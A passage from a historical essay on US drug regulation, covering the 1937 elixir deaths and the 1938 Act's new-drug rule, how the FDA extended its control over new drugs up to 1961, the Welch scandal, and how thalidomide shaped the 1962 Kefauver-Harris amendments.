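Both houses of Congress asked the Department of Agriculture to report on the deaths. The FDA belonged to the department, so the official account came from people who had spent four years promoting a new law. *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from the British medical defence body MDDUS, says the report presented the deaths as avoidable and as proof that the law had to change. The report included a photograph and a letter sent to Roosevelt by the mother of a girl who had died.

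The department's interpretation of the disaster was one of several possible. Massengill's owner said he had supplied a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the results. A harsher critic could have blamed one careless firm and asked for heavier penalties, or urged the House to pass S. 5 as it stood. On this point, the record supports Carpenter's view that officials helped decide what the disaster meant.

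In that autumn's special session, Copeland introduced S. 3073, which barred from interstate commerce any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" unless its packer held an official finding that the drug was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a similar but more detailed bill, H.R. 9341, and a House committee put his text into S. 5 with small changes.

| Bill | What it would have done about a dangerous drug | What happened to it |
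|---|---|---|
| S. 1944, June 1933 | Let officials seize it after sale | Sponsors rewrote it after hostile hearings |
| S. 2000 and S. 2800, 1934 | The same, with a slightly narrower definition of danger | S. 2800 got an hour on the Senate floor and no vote |
| S. 5, 1935–36 | The same, with limits on repeated seizures | Died when the House rejected a compromise on advertising |
| S. 5, early 1937 | The same, with looser limits on seizures | Passed the Senate and waited in the House |
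| S. 3073, late 1937 | Kept a new drug off sale without an official finding | Passed the Senate in May 1938 |
| H.R. 9341, after the deaths | Required an application to the Secretary before sale | Became part of S. 5, and law in June 1938 |

No bill before the deaths contained a premarket rule for new drugs. Cavers calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for the provision. Ballentine and Junod, who were friendly to the FDA and had no reason to play down its foresight, also say the provision was added after the poisonings.

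It is harder to say who wrote the clause. FDA officials very probably had a large part in the text, but the evidence is circumstantial. Cavers names the bills' sponsors but doesn't say who wrote the clause. He says that Copeland kept in constant touch with the FDA and consulted it on amendments, and that the House committee did so to a lesser extent. C. W. Crawford, the head of enforcement who had worked on the 1933 draft, was the agency's main link with Congress. Copeland's adviser, Ole Salthe, had enforced food and drug law for him in New York, and the House's legislative counsel tidied the bill's language in its last two years. MDDUS says that the department's report was the basis for the redraft.

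The 1933 bill did not include a rule requiring review of drugs before sale, so the 1937 deaths are the best explanation for why Congress adopted one. If the bill had included it, the deaths would explain little more than the date of the Act. The agency's reputation better explains who wrote the rule, since the agency was close to the people who produced a workable text within weeks, though they were not reusing an old plan.

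Most of the rest of the 1938 Act did come from the earlier bills, including the coverage of cosmetics and medical devices and the power to seize drugs that were dangerous when used as directed. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* describes Congress as passing the Act in reaction to the calamity, which is about right for the new-drug section, the Act's most important clause, but too simple for everything else. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, describes FDA officials as exploiting opportunities to expand their influence. That fits the autumn of 1937 better than the idea that they had been waiting for years with a premarket review bill ready.

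The Senate passed S. 3073 as a separate bill, without debate, on 5 May 1938. Senators were evidently willing to require review of new drugs whether or not the general reform bill, S. 5, survived. The long campaign for S. 5 had produced a convenient bill to carry the rule, but the rule might have become law without it.

### What the new rule required

The rule applied to "new drugs". Under the Act, a drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the uses on its label, or if studies had found it safe but people had not yet used it to a material extent or for a material time. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt unless their makers changed the claimed uses. Elixir Sulfanilamide would have counted as new because of its untried solvent, even though doctors knew the active ingredient well.

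Along with the label and manufacturing details, the maker had to send the Secretary full reports of its safety studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, and samples on request. The Secretary could refuse the application, after a hearing, on any of four grounds:

- The safety tests were inadequate.
- The tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing methods could not keep the drug up to standard.
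- There was not enough information to decide whether the drug was safe.

The second and fourth grounds put the burden of proof on the maker. Officials could reject a drug because the maker had not shown it to be safe, even if they could not show that it was harmful.

Under the enacted law, an application took effect after 60 days, or 180 at most, unless officials refused it, so a maker could sell a drug if they did nothing. S. 3073, as Cavers quotes it, would have required the maker to hold an official finding before selling, which amounts to premarket approval. The enacted law required only premarket notification, though it gave officials strong grounds for objecting. Cavers gives no reason for the change, but Congress in effect considered a full veto in 1937 and did not adopt one for another 24 years.

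Officials could suspend an application in force if new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe, or if the maker had made untrue statements in it. They could exempt experimental drugs that went to qualified experts. The government could seize a new drug with no application on file at any time after it crossed a state line. A company could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, even if the judge found the company's scientists more convincing.

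Most of the Act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it, but the new-drug section and the bans on dangerous drugs and cosmetics applied immediately.

### Apples, advertising and the end of the stalemate

The deaths did not end all opposition to S. 5, and the House did not pass it until June 1938. The last dispute was over insecticide residues on fruit. Apple growers feared that the Secretary would set strict limits, and they wanted courts to be able to judge the science afresh. The House committee gave them a provision that let anyone affected by a new regulation ask any of more than eighty district courts to block it, so a single hostile judge could have suspended a rule for the whole country.

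Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, told two members of the committee that "it would be better to continue the old law in effect" than to accept the growers' provision. He was prepared to lose the bill, including its new-drug section, about half a year after the poisonings. The House passed the bill on 1 June with the provision intact. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the provision, the House gave its final approval on 13 June, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

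In Ruth Lamb's papers, Junod found a story about these last weeks. Lamb had sold the film rights to her book for about $2,000. When the bill seemed to be stalling in the Senate, a rumour spread that a studio planned a film about the elixir, with the child star Shirley Temple as a possible victim. One of the bill's remaining opponents is supposed to have raged about it on the Senate floor. Lamb hinted that somebody had started the rumour to put pressure on him. Junod does not vouch for the story, which rests on the word of Lamb, whose job was publicity.

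By then Congress had settled the advertising dispute in the FTC's favor. In January 1938 the House voted to strengthen the FTC's powers over food, drug and cosmetic advertising, in a bill designed to keep those powers from the FDA. The Senate agreed in March, and Copeland admitted that the House would "never agree" to give the FDA control of drug and cosmetic advertising. The settlement removed the issue that had killed the general bill in 1936, and it may explain the timing of the general Act as well as the deaths do.

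Two or three months after FDA inspectors had tracked down almost every bottle of the elixir, the House again refused to give the agency authority over advertising. This also counts against the idea that the recall made Congress trust the FDA with more power generally. Congress extended the agency's authority over the specific danger that the elixir had exposed. The FDA was the only federal agency that policed the safety of medicines, so Congress's choice of the FDA to review new drugs is little evidence of how much legislators admired it.

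### Politics, industry and doctors

New Deal politics does not explain the Act well. The record suggests that Roosevelt did not make the reform a priority, although Gordon says he did. He approved the start of the work in 1933, sent Congress one message about it in March 1935, and occasionally told congressional leaders that he wanted a satisfactory law. Cavers thinks Roosevelt feared that giving this bill equal standing would endanger more important ones, and notes that it was hard to present as a cure for the Depression. Tugwell's resignation in 1937 may have helped the bill more than anything else the administration did, because opponents had used his name so effectively against it.

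Industry influence is a more serious rival explanation. The publisher's description of the book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* presents the Act as the result of a long battle between interest groups. Industry did win a good deal. The FTC kept control of advertising, food makers escaped official grades, and growers got easier access to the courts.

James Hoge, the lawyer for the main association of patent-medicine makers, went further, writing in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that a large part of industry had seen the practical worth of the new legislation to producers as well as consumers. He was hardly neutral, having drafted one of the rival bills in 1935. But his claim is partly true, because established firms stood to gain if the law drove out swindlers who gave the whole trade a bad name. Cavers also says that company lawyers proposed several useful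 amendments.

None of this accounts for the new-drug rule. Cavers mentions no industry sponsor for it and, more surprisingly, no industry campaign against it, though it imposed a heavier duty on drug makers than many clauses they had spent years fighting. He explains that companies never opposed reform with full force because they depended on public goodwill. That may also explain their silence on this rule, since defending a right to sell untested medicine after the elixir deaths would have put that goodwill at risk.

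The American Medical Association was not the driving force either. In 1933 it sent nobody to testify and only filed a brief complaining about the Secretary's powers. In 1934 its representative denied a rumour that it had written the bill, and Cavers found the denial easy to believe because the representative's support was so lukewarm. In 1938 its journal condemned the apple growers' amendment. Its most important contribution was the laboratory work that identified the poison.

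### Did the public force Congress to act?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Carpenter and Gisela Sin, studies the 1938 Act using the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and Copeland. They begin with the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's version of the disaster account, and point out that scholars apply that account to very different events, such as the publication of a novel like *The Jungle*, an industrial accident or a slow epidemic of birth defects.

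The disaster account requires the public to have pressed for a law, which is doubtful in 1938. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the elixir, so the public knew about the deaths, but it knew very little about the legislation. Cavers found that the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in the five years, in a story about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He could name only three major newspapers that consistently supported the bill. The large magazines, which had campaigned for the 1906 law, were silent or hostile, and he blamed their fear of losing advertising.

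The Tulsa mother wrote to Roosevelt asking him to stop such sales, and Gordon says that Congress came under growing pressure from the public, women's groups and consumer organisations after the deaths. But the best-documented pressure came from the FDA and from groups that had already been working on the bill for years. The deaths seem to have influenced Congress more directly than the usual story allows, without the need for a mass movement. Legislators asked for a report within weeks, the department told them what the law lacked, and companies that had fought hard over grades, labels and seizures let the new-drug rule through. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer organisations around the country were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

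## How did the FDA extend its control of new drugs between 1938 and 1961?

Congress changed the FDA's authority over new drugs very little between 1938 and 1962, but the agency's control over them grew anyway. Junod points out in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the 1938 Act did not truly require approval. By 1956 officials talked as though it did. Holland, then the FDA's medical director, described his reviewers' task in *Drugs and Medical Devices* as "permitting or denying" the introduction of a new drug.

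The FDA gained this control without a new statute, which looks like the growth the reputation account predicts. But the 1938 Act contained powers that officials had not yet used, and drug science advanced quickly in these years. Either could have produced the same growth.

### Asking for more data

A company applied to the FDA's New Drug Branch on Form 356. According to an FDA history of drug applications, reviewers could allow the drug onto the market, reject it or ask for more data. To reject it, they had to offer the company a hearing. A request for more data needed no hearing, and it also kept the drug off the market while the company gathered the data.

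The Act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" but did not specify the tests, so officials could decide what was adequate. It did not require animal studies, for example, but in 1956 Smith, the head of the New Drug Branch, wrote in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* that reviewers usually considered them necessary. They wanted long animal studies of drugs for chronic conditions such as arthritis or epilepsy, and shorter ones for an anaesthetic that a patient would have once. They also wanted details of the patients in the company's trials, including their age, sex, dose and side effects, and whether the treatment had worked.

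By the end of January 1956 the FDA had received 10,350 applications, some of them for veterinary drugs, and had let 7,365 take effect. According to Smith, about 1,800 of the rest were incomplete, 600 turned out not to involve new drugs, and 100 were pending. Companies had withdrawn another 500 or so, usually because officials objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate. Smith has no category for formal refusals, so there were probably very few. Officials had stopped or delayed more than a fifth of all applications, mostly by telling companies that their evidence was not good enough.

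The FDA's historian has compiled yearly figures, mostly for human drugs alone. They show no steady trend in the proportion that got through:

| Years to 30 June | Applications received | Applications that took effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–43 | 5,311 | 3,617 | 68% |
| 1944–47 | 953 | 528 | 55% |
| 1950–53 | 1,488 | 1,137 | 76% |
| 1954–57 | 2,003 | 1,249 | 62% |
| 1958–61 | 1,343 | 882 | 66% |

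The ratios are rough, because some applications arrived in one year and took effect in a later one, and the 1953 figures include animal drugs. Still, the ratio should have fallen if officials had become stricter and companies had not reacted. Companies probably learned what the reviewers wanted. Smith says that applications had improved and that companies were investigating new drugs more thoroughly than ever. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of the FDA's power, since a regulator that every company tried to satisfy would rarely need to refuse an application.

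Some applications went through quickly. When the drug company Searle first applied to sell Enovid, the hormone pill that later became the first oral contraceptive, the reviewers finished within the 60 days the Act allowed, according to *Women's Trials* (2002), a history of the pill. A patron of the research still called the FDA "slow as molasses" at the time.

### What counted as a new drug

The controls applied only to new drugs. A company could sell any other drug without telling the FDA, so officials gained more control by defining "new" broadly. Under their regulations, a drug could count as new if the company changed its coating or the liquid that carried it, combined two old drugs, or altered the proportions of an old mixture. A new use, dosage schedule or way of taking a familiar drug could also make it new.

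A drug counted as new until doctors had used it widely, and until then any competitor that wanted to sell it had to file its own application and evidence. The original maker had to apply again to change the formula, the manufacturing process or the label. Companies commonly applied first for a narrow range of uses, as Searle did, and asked for more later. By 1956 the branch was receiving more than 4,500 supplementary applications and related letters a year.

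Companies sometimes disputed whether a product was new. The courts had the final say, but Smith reports that companies generally accepted the FDA's advice. In this respect, the FDA's effective power went further than its statutory authority. Reputation may explain little of this, however, because a company that ignored the advice and lost in court could have its stock seized.

### The prescription-only rule

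In 1938, the FDA issued regulations that created a class of drugs pharmacists could sell only on prescription. The new Act required labels to carry adequate directions for use and warnings against unsafe doses, but for some drugs no label could make it safe for patients to treat themselves. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments* says that officials began to identify these drugs, including the sulfa drugs, within two months of the Act's passage.

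Marks (1995), in *Revisiting 'The origins of compulsory drug prescriptions'*, used the FDA's administrative records to argue that industry initiated the prescription rule and the FDA then agreed to it. A company might have wanted the rule because it no longer had to write directions that would keep an untrained buyer safe. Some writers have treated the rule as an arbitrary extension of the agency's power, but Marks found that people at the time understood and accepted the reasons for it. He explains the later changes to the regulations as an FDA effort to curb abuses by industry.

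Officials, companies and health practitioners argued over which drugs should require a prescription until Congress settled the matter in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951. The amendment wrote into law a division between prescription and over-the-counter drugs that the FDA had maintained by regulation for 13 years. This is modest evidence that legislators trusted the agency, though they had little reason to abolish a division that companies had asked for.

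The rule also took a lot of work to enforce. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the FDA spent more of its regulatory effort on the abuse of amphetamines and barbiturates than on all other drug problems combined.

### Effectiveness as a question of safety

The 1938 Act did not require a company to show that its drug worked, but officials considered effectiveness anyway. For serious diseases such as cancer, they reasoned that a useless drug could kill even if it was not toxic, because patients might take it instead of proper treatment. Diabetics had died after choosing Banbar over insulin. Junod says officials kept many worthless products for cancer and diabetes off the market by ruling that they were "unsafe".

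Reviewers also weighed the benefits of drugs that did work against their dangers, which Smith called a "calculated risk". If doctors had other, fairly safe ways to treat a condition, a drug for it needed a wide margin between the effective and toxic doses. Reviewers let through a drug they knew to be dangerous only if it could save or prolong life and no safer remedy was effective, so they had to judge whether drugs worked.

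According to Reason's review of Carpenter's book, this cost-benefit test made it possible to ask whether a drug performed better than a placebo or the drugs already on sale. Opponents argued that doctors should judge effectiveness case by case, and that the Act gave the FDA no authority to judge it. The Act's wording supports the officials more than this argument suggests. A company had to show that its drug was safe under the conditions on its label, and a useless drug is hardly safe for someone with a fatal disease, though the opponents had a better case when the illness was mild.

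Officials could not keep out every useless drug this way. In 1962 Congress authorised a review of the drugs the FDA had let through on safety alone. An FDA anniversary booklet says about 4,000 of them were still on the market. The review would hardly have been needed if officials had been judging effectiveness thoroughly all along.

### A small staff and poor evidence

In 1960 the FDA had only seven full-time physicians reviewing drug applications, according to Capital & Main. It received 368 applications in the year to June 1960, about one a week for each physician, not counting supplementary applications. This shortage of staff was especially risky because a drug could go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline. Requests for more data also gave overworked reviewers more time, which may be one reason officials relied on such requests so heavily.

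Holland put the inspection staff, which covered food as well as drugs, at about 250 in 1956. The field force that tracked down the elixir in 1937 was about the same size.

A Citizens Advisory Committee first met in February 1955 to assess how well the FDA was administering its laws. According to an FDA chronology, the committee's findings led the agency's resources to grow over the next several years, especially its laboratories. By August a House committee had taken up a resolution to publish the findings (House of Representatives, *Authorizing printing of report of Citizens' Advisory Committee*, 1955). Congress evidently accepted that the FDA needed more money. But the new laboratories did not solve the shortage of medical reviewers, as the figure for 1960 shows.

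The evidence companies sent in was often poor. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later called it "essentially a bunch of testimonials". He recalled that a company physician would hand out samples to local doctors, and a doctor would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine. Academic research was not always much better. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group, meaning patients who did not get the drug, to compare with those who did.

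The 1938 Act let FDA officials make rules for experimental drugs, but Junod says they did not use this power to regulate clinical trials until 1961. On the eve of the Second World War, FDA scientists published advice on trial design in the American Medical Association's journal, with a disclaimer that it was "a pattern, and not a regulation". Louis Lasagna, an expert in clinical pharmacology, later told Senator Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry that it was "shocking" for patients to receive experimental drugs without any prior FDA regulation.

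This restraint is hard to reconcile with the view that officials always try to expand their powers. Henry Miller, a former FDA official who reviewed Carpenter's book for Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators seek new responsibilities and bigger budgets. He adds that they prefer delay, because approving a harmful drug can end a career while few people notice a good drug that never arrives. His theory explains why reviewers kept asking for data, but not why the agency left clinical trials alone for 23 years.

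### Henry Welch's outside earnings

Penicillin and four other antibiotics were exempt from the new-drug section of the Act. The FDA certified them under a separate system, and Henry Welch ran the division responsible. Welch joined the FDA in 1938, and during the war he grew penicillin in a small pilot plant to work out standards for its purity and strength. In 1960, Time called him the "undisputed czar of the industry".

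In 1952 Welch began editing medical journals for MD Publications, a New York company. He got 7.5 per cent of the net advertising income and half the net income from reprints. Drug companies advertised heavily in the most lucrative journal, which went free to up to 60,000 doctors. They also bought large numbers of reprints to send to doctors, because most of the articles were favourable to new antibiotics. The companies' own researchers had often written the articles.

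Welch earned $173,293 from reprints. He made another $36,750 from a company that he and his publisher owned with their wives. The company published the papers from a yearly symposium on antibiotics that Welch's own division helped to sponsor. In all, he received $260,766 from the interests he was supposed to regulate, over a period when his salary never exceeded $17,500 a year.

The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly's *Administered Prices* (1960) devotes a volume to Welch, covering six days of hearings that May and June. The case damaged the FDA's moral reputation. Welch had so much power over companies' products that they had a reason to buy his goodwill. This is a weakness in Carpenter's loop of power and reputation, because power can also undermine an agency's reputation.

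### How good was the FDA's reputation?

Some audiences thought well of the agency. For the fiftieth anniversary of the 1906 Act, Time's *There Ought to Be a Law* (1956) described a "robust" FDA that judged more than $60 billion worth of products each year. Congress gave the agency more money after 1955. Drug companies generally accepted its advice, and some of its officials had worked in the industry, including Holland, who had been medical director of Armour Laboratories before he joined the FDA in 1954.

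Doctors' views are harder to judge. The American Medical Association had tested drugs since 1905 and awarded a seal to those it accepted, but it ended the scheme in 1955 and closed its laboratory. Reason attributes this to the FDA's rise. Junod notes that the association's journals had accepted advertisements only for drugs with the seal, so ending the scheme brought in far more advertising revenue. Doctors may have trusted the FDA to take over the work, but the association also had a financial reason to stop.

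The FDA's standing was weakest among research scientists. Lasagna testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Junod, an FDA historian, says medical researchers and officials at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration then knew more about running good trials than the FDA did. Some FDA staff were unhappy too. Time reported that John Nestor, a paediatrician who joined the New Drug Division at about the end of this period, later told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had approved too many drugs too fast.

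Carpenter does not claim that the FDA had a settled reputation in these years. His 2007 outline calls the chapter on 1947 to 1961 "The Ambiguous Emergence of U.S. Pharmaceutical Regulation", and the next chapter, on the "crystallization" of the agency's reputation, begins in 1961.

### Law, science or reputation?

The 1938 Act explains most of the growth in the FDA's control over new drugs. The best evidence is that, at the same time and with the same reputation, the FDA was strong in some areas and weak in others, depending on what the law allowed.

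Doubt about a new drug counted against the company, but for an old drug with a misleading label, the FDA had to prove its case in court. Holland complained that when a scientific witness admitted uncertainty, jurors often took it as reasonable doubt. The FDA could only help the Federal Trade Commission with laboratory studies on advertising. A strong reputation did not make up for the powers the FDA lacked over old drugs and advertising.

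According to Reason, in the 1950s the FDA began to require its approval of package inserts and even of the brochures that companies sent to doctors. Junod says that the 1938 Act did not let officials determine the text and layout of labels. Both may be right, because reviewers could get the wording they wanted by holding up an application until the company changed it. This skillful use of the law was a form of bureaucratic entrepreneurship, but it depended on officials' legal power to hold up a drug.

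Advances in pharmacology explain why the FDA had so much to review and how its reviewers could ask for better evidence. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis that assigned patients to treatment at random, so that doctors could not pick the healthier ones for the new drug. The former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk says that some American companies were adopting randomised trials before the law required controlled studies. But science alone cannot explain the FDA's control, because European scientists had the same knowledge and thalidomide still went on sale in Europe.

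The Welch scandal is a rough test of the reputation account. If companies had deferred to the FDA mainly because they respected it, its control over new drugs should have weakened after the hearings in 1960. The FDA's figures show no sign of that. The number of applications that took effect was 60 per cent of the number received in the year to June 1960, 59 per cent the next year and 39 per cent in the year to June 1962, just before Kelsey became famous. The test is imperfect because Welch ran the antibiotics division, and companies may not have blamed the New Drug Branch for what he did. But reviewers could still hold up a drug, so companies had to satisfy them whatever they thought of the agency.

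## Did thalidomide, or the FDA's handling of it, produce the 1962 law?

Thalidomide did not give Congress the idea of a new drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced his first drug bill on 15 June 1960, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department, sent Congress a draft of its own on 1 July. The company that wanted to sell thalidomide in the United States did not apply until September.

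Thalidomide may still have determined whether a law passed and how strong it was. In the summer of 1962, a Senate committee negotiated one version of Kefauver's bill before most Americans had heard of the drug and another after newspapers had widely reported the story. Comparing the two versions is a fairly good way to see what the news changed.

### A bill about prices

Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, wanted cheaper drugs. In 1959, after investigating the steel industry, his subcommittee turned to prescription medicines. In the FDA's interview *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012), the agency's historian John Swann describes how the hearings spread to other subjects. A former drug-company executive criticised the industry's advertising, then added that some of the products didn't work.

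The department had been considering new drug controls long before Kefauver proposed any, according to Theodore Ellenbogen, the lawyer who drafted most of its food and drug bills. He told the historian Richard McFadyen in an interview (National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen*, 1974) that one of these was a rule requiring companies to prove that a new drug works. Government witnesses were not allowed to ask Congress for legislation that the administration had not yet cleared. But on 3 June 1960 the Secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Kefauver's subcommittee that a statement by George Larrick, the FDA commissioner, called for proof of effectiveness. Ellenbogen called this a "round-about way" of getting the idea before the public.

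The department's draft of 1 July would have widened the FDA's power to inspect factories, required companies to keep records of side effects, and extended batch testing to all antibiotics. It would also have let officials treat a drug as adulterated if its maker's manufacturing controls were inadequate. It did not require proof of effectiveness. Flemming expected to decide on that within days and did not want to hold up the rest.

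Ellenbogen wrote in a memo at the time that the department submitted the bill on a "crash" basis. McFadyen thinks Kefauver hurried the department into acting. Ellenbogen insisted that the department would have made the same proposals anyway, though he had forgotten about the 1960 bill until McFadyen reminded him. The letters support McFadyen on the timing. Ellenbogen is more convincing on the content, since Flemming and Larrick described most of these proposals before Kefauver introduced a bill.

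Kefauver's main bill, S. 1552, followed in 1961. It combined the officials' proposals with his own plans to lower prices. The holder of a drug patent would have had a three-year monopoly, then been required to license the drug to any qualified competitor for an 8 per cent royalty. A company could not have patented a modified version of an existing drug unless the Secretary found it significantly better as a treatment. The bill would also have required proof of effectiveness and stopped drugs from going on sale simply because officials had missed a deadline. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it.

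The Kennedy administration wanted the safety provisions but took no clear position on the patent ones. In the spring of 1962 a committee under Senator John McClellan recommended cutting back the patent provisions. On 10 April Kennedy wrote to James Eastland, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, urging him to move ahead with the rest. Ellenbogen believed that Kefauver had lobbied hard to stop the White House from sending Congress a rival bill. The department therefore gave its own drug bill to Representative Oren Harris, with a letter implying that he had asked for it. Harris introduced the bill as H.R. 11581.

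### Frances Kelsey and the application

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative under the name Kevadon. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug in 1956, and companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries. Overdosing on it seemed almost impossible.

The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She had reviewed articles on new drugs for the American Medical Association's journal and practised medicine in South Dakota. Swann says she found Merrell's evidence closer to testimonials than to rigorous research. The application also lacked studies of long-term toxicity, which she wanted because patients might take a sedative for months. She returned it as incomplete before the 60-day deadline.

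Merrell repeatedly pressed for clearance, but Kelsey kept asking for better data. The company complained to her superior in the Bureau of Medicine and threatened to go to the commissioner, but her colleagues and superiors supported her.

Early in 1961 Kelsey learned from a British medical journal that doctors had linked thalidomide to peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition that affects the hands and feet. She then asked Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, although nobody yet knew that it caused birth defects. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and other FDA staff shared her concern.

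Late in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with stunted or missing limbs. The German maker withdrew it, and the British seller soon did the same. Merrell did not withdraw its American application until March 1962.

Kelsey's work was careful and brave, but she did not foresee the disaster. She held Merrell to an ordinary standard of evidence for more than a year, long enough for doctors elsewhere to discover the harm.

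### The drug Merrell had already given out

Thalidomide reached American patients anyway, through the 1938 Act's exemption for experimental drugs. The FDA assumed Merrell's study was typical, with a few dozen doctors. Swann says over 1,000 doctors received the drug and gave it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, more than 600 of them pregnant. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls the study an "unregulated clinical trial" with about 20,000 patients.

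*A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), written for Congress, reports a 1962 FDA survey that found doctors had given thalidomide to 3,879 women of childbearing age, nine of whom had a malformed child. Swann's more recent total is about 17 American cases. In roughly seven of them, the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

The FDA had kept thalidomide out of pharmacies but had not controlled what Merrell gave to doctors. The agency was partly at fault, because it had made little use of its power over experimental drugs. The response was also slow. In April 1962 Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who had seen the injured babies in Europe, described them to Kelsey and her colleague John Nestor. In August President Kennedy was still warning at a press conference that Americans might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets.

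### Before and after the headlines

In June 1962 Eastland arranged private talks on Kefauver's bill. Ellenbogen and a colleague, Jerry Sonosky, represented the department. They met with lawyers for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the trade body of the large drug companies. Ellenbogen suggested that Kefauver should have a representative there, but Eastland disagreed.

By then the industry wanted a law, because Kefauver's hearings had given it what Ellenbogen called a "black eye". Its lawyers accepted that companies should have to show that new drugs worked, as long as "substantial evidence" was enough. They opposed binding federal rules on manufacturing practice and did not want inspectors looking at staff qualifications.

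When the full committee met, Kefauver found it was considering amendments he had never seen. He rushed to the Senate floor and denounced his colleagues. Sonosky later said the department could live with the amendments. Ellenbogen denied he had ever agreed to them, but admitted he thought the result better than the existing law.

Kefauver's staff gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*. Taussig had already told Congress about the birth defects, and a couple of press reports had appeared, but they had attracted little attention. On 15 July the *Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page, with a headline that called her a "heroine" of the FDA. Newspapers around the world picked it up.

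On 3 August Kennedy sent Eastland amendments to strengthen the bill, nearly all drafted by Ellenbogen. In his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962), Kennedy wrote of protecting the public from "unsafe and worthless drug products". The phrase covered both thalidomide's danger and the older complaint that some drugs did nothing. This time Kefauver's staff took part in the negotiations. *Time* reported that both houses passed the final bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

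The versions differed most on whether a company had to prove that its drug worked and on what happened if officials missed their deadline.

| Version | Proof that the drug works | If officials did nothing by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 Act | Not required | The drug could go on sale |
| Department's draft, July 1960 | Not required | No change |
| S. 1552, 1961 | Required | No deadline, and no sale without approval |
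| H.R. 11581, spring 1962 | Required | The drug stayed off sale |
| Senate committee, first version | "Substantial evidence", not yet defined | The drug could go on sale |
| Drug Amendments, October 1962 | Substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations | The drug stayed off sale |

### What thalidomide changed in the text

Thalidomide had less influence on the effectiveness requirement than on the law's other provisions. Officials had proposed the requirement in 1960, Kefauver had put it in his bill in 1961, and the industry's lawyers had accepted a version of it before the *Post* story appeared. It would not have protected anyone from thalidomide, because the drug seemed to work well as a sedative.

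How strict the requirement should be was less settled. Some FDA officials wanted companies to provide "clear and convincing" proof. Ellenbogen thought this went too far, because good experts might disagree about a drug, and he remembered that doctors had once laughed at Louis Pasteur. The industry chose the phrase "substantial evidence" as a compromise that would limit the FDA. The FDA disliked the phrase because it was so vague. Congress then defined it to require well-controlled investigations, and it became the FDA's main ground for demanding better trials.

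Thalidomide had a clearer effect on the change from premarket notification to premarket approval. Kefauver had proposed a full veto in 1961, but the Senate committee dropped it from its first version of the bill. That version gave officials 90 to 180 days to approve a drug or offer the company a hearing, and if they did neither, the drug could go on sale. After the news about thalidomide, the committee removed automatic clearance.

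The practical difference was smaller than it sounds. Under the 1938 Act, the time spent on a hearing counted towards the 180-day limit. Even the committee's first version stopped counting time once officials had offered a hearing, so the hearing could take as long as necessary. Ellenbogen thought the FDA would have had to be negligent to let a drug through by default. But the FDA's handful of reviewers might well have missed some deadlines.

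The 1962 law's sections on experimental drugs match what went wrong with thalidomide most closely. In 1964 Larrick listed ten defects the FDA had seen in the 1938 Act, among them the deadlines, the lack of an effectiveness requirement and the weak controls on advertising. As Lehnhard summarises the list, thalidomide illustrates only one defect, the poor control of experimental drugs.

Other parts of the Act came from elsewhere. The industry proposed that all manufacturers register with the government and be inspected every two years, because the large companies wanted inspectors to visit their small competitors too. Kefauver probably contributed the rule that labels must show a drug's common name in type at least half as large as the brand name. The publicity rescued his safety provisions, but most of his measures on drug prices, his original cause, failed.

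McFadyen's conclusion that there would probably have been no law without thalidomide may be too strong. In his own interview, he described a department, an industry association and several leading senators who by June all wanted some kind of bill. A weaker law in 1962 or soon afterwards seems at least as likely as no law, though the House had not yet acted and time was short.

### Did the FDA gain power because it had succeeded?

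After the FDA kept thalidomide off the market, Keith Whittington writes in Reason, it was able to "exploit that success" to win its new powers. The success did shape the story Americans read, which was about an official who had protected them from a dangerous drug. The obvious lesson was to give people like her more authority. If the FDA had cleared thalidomide in 1960, Kefauver could still have used the disaster to demand a stronger law, but the headlines would have been about the agency's failure.

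Kefauver, however, was the main person who exploited the success. His staff gave the story to the *Post* when his bill was in trouble. *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation* (2012), an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, also credits him, saying that legislators and Kefauver in particular "saw an opening". The amendments that followed came from the White House and the department's lawyers.

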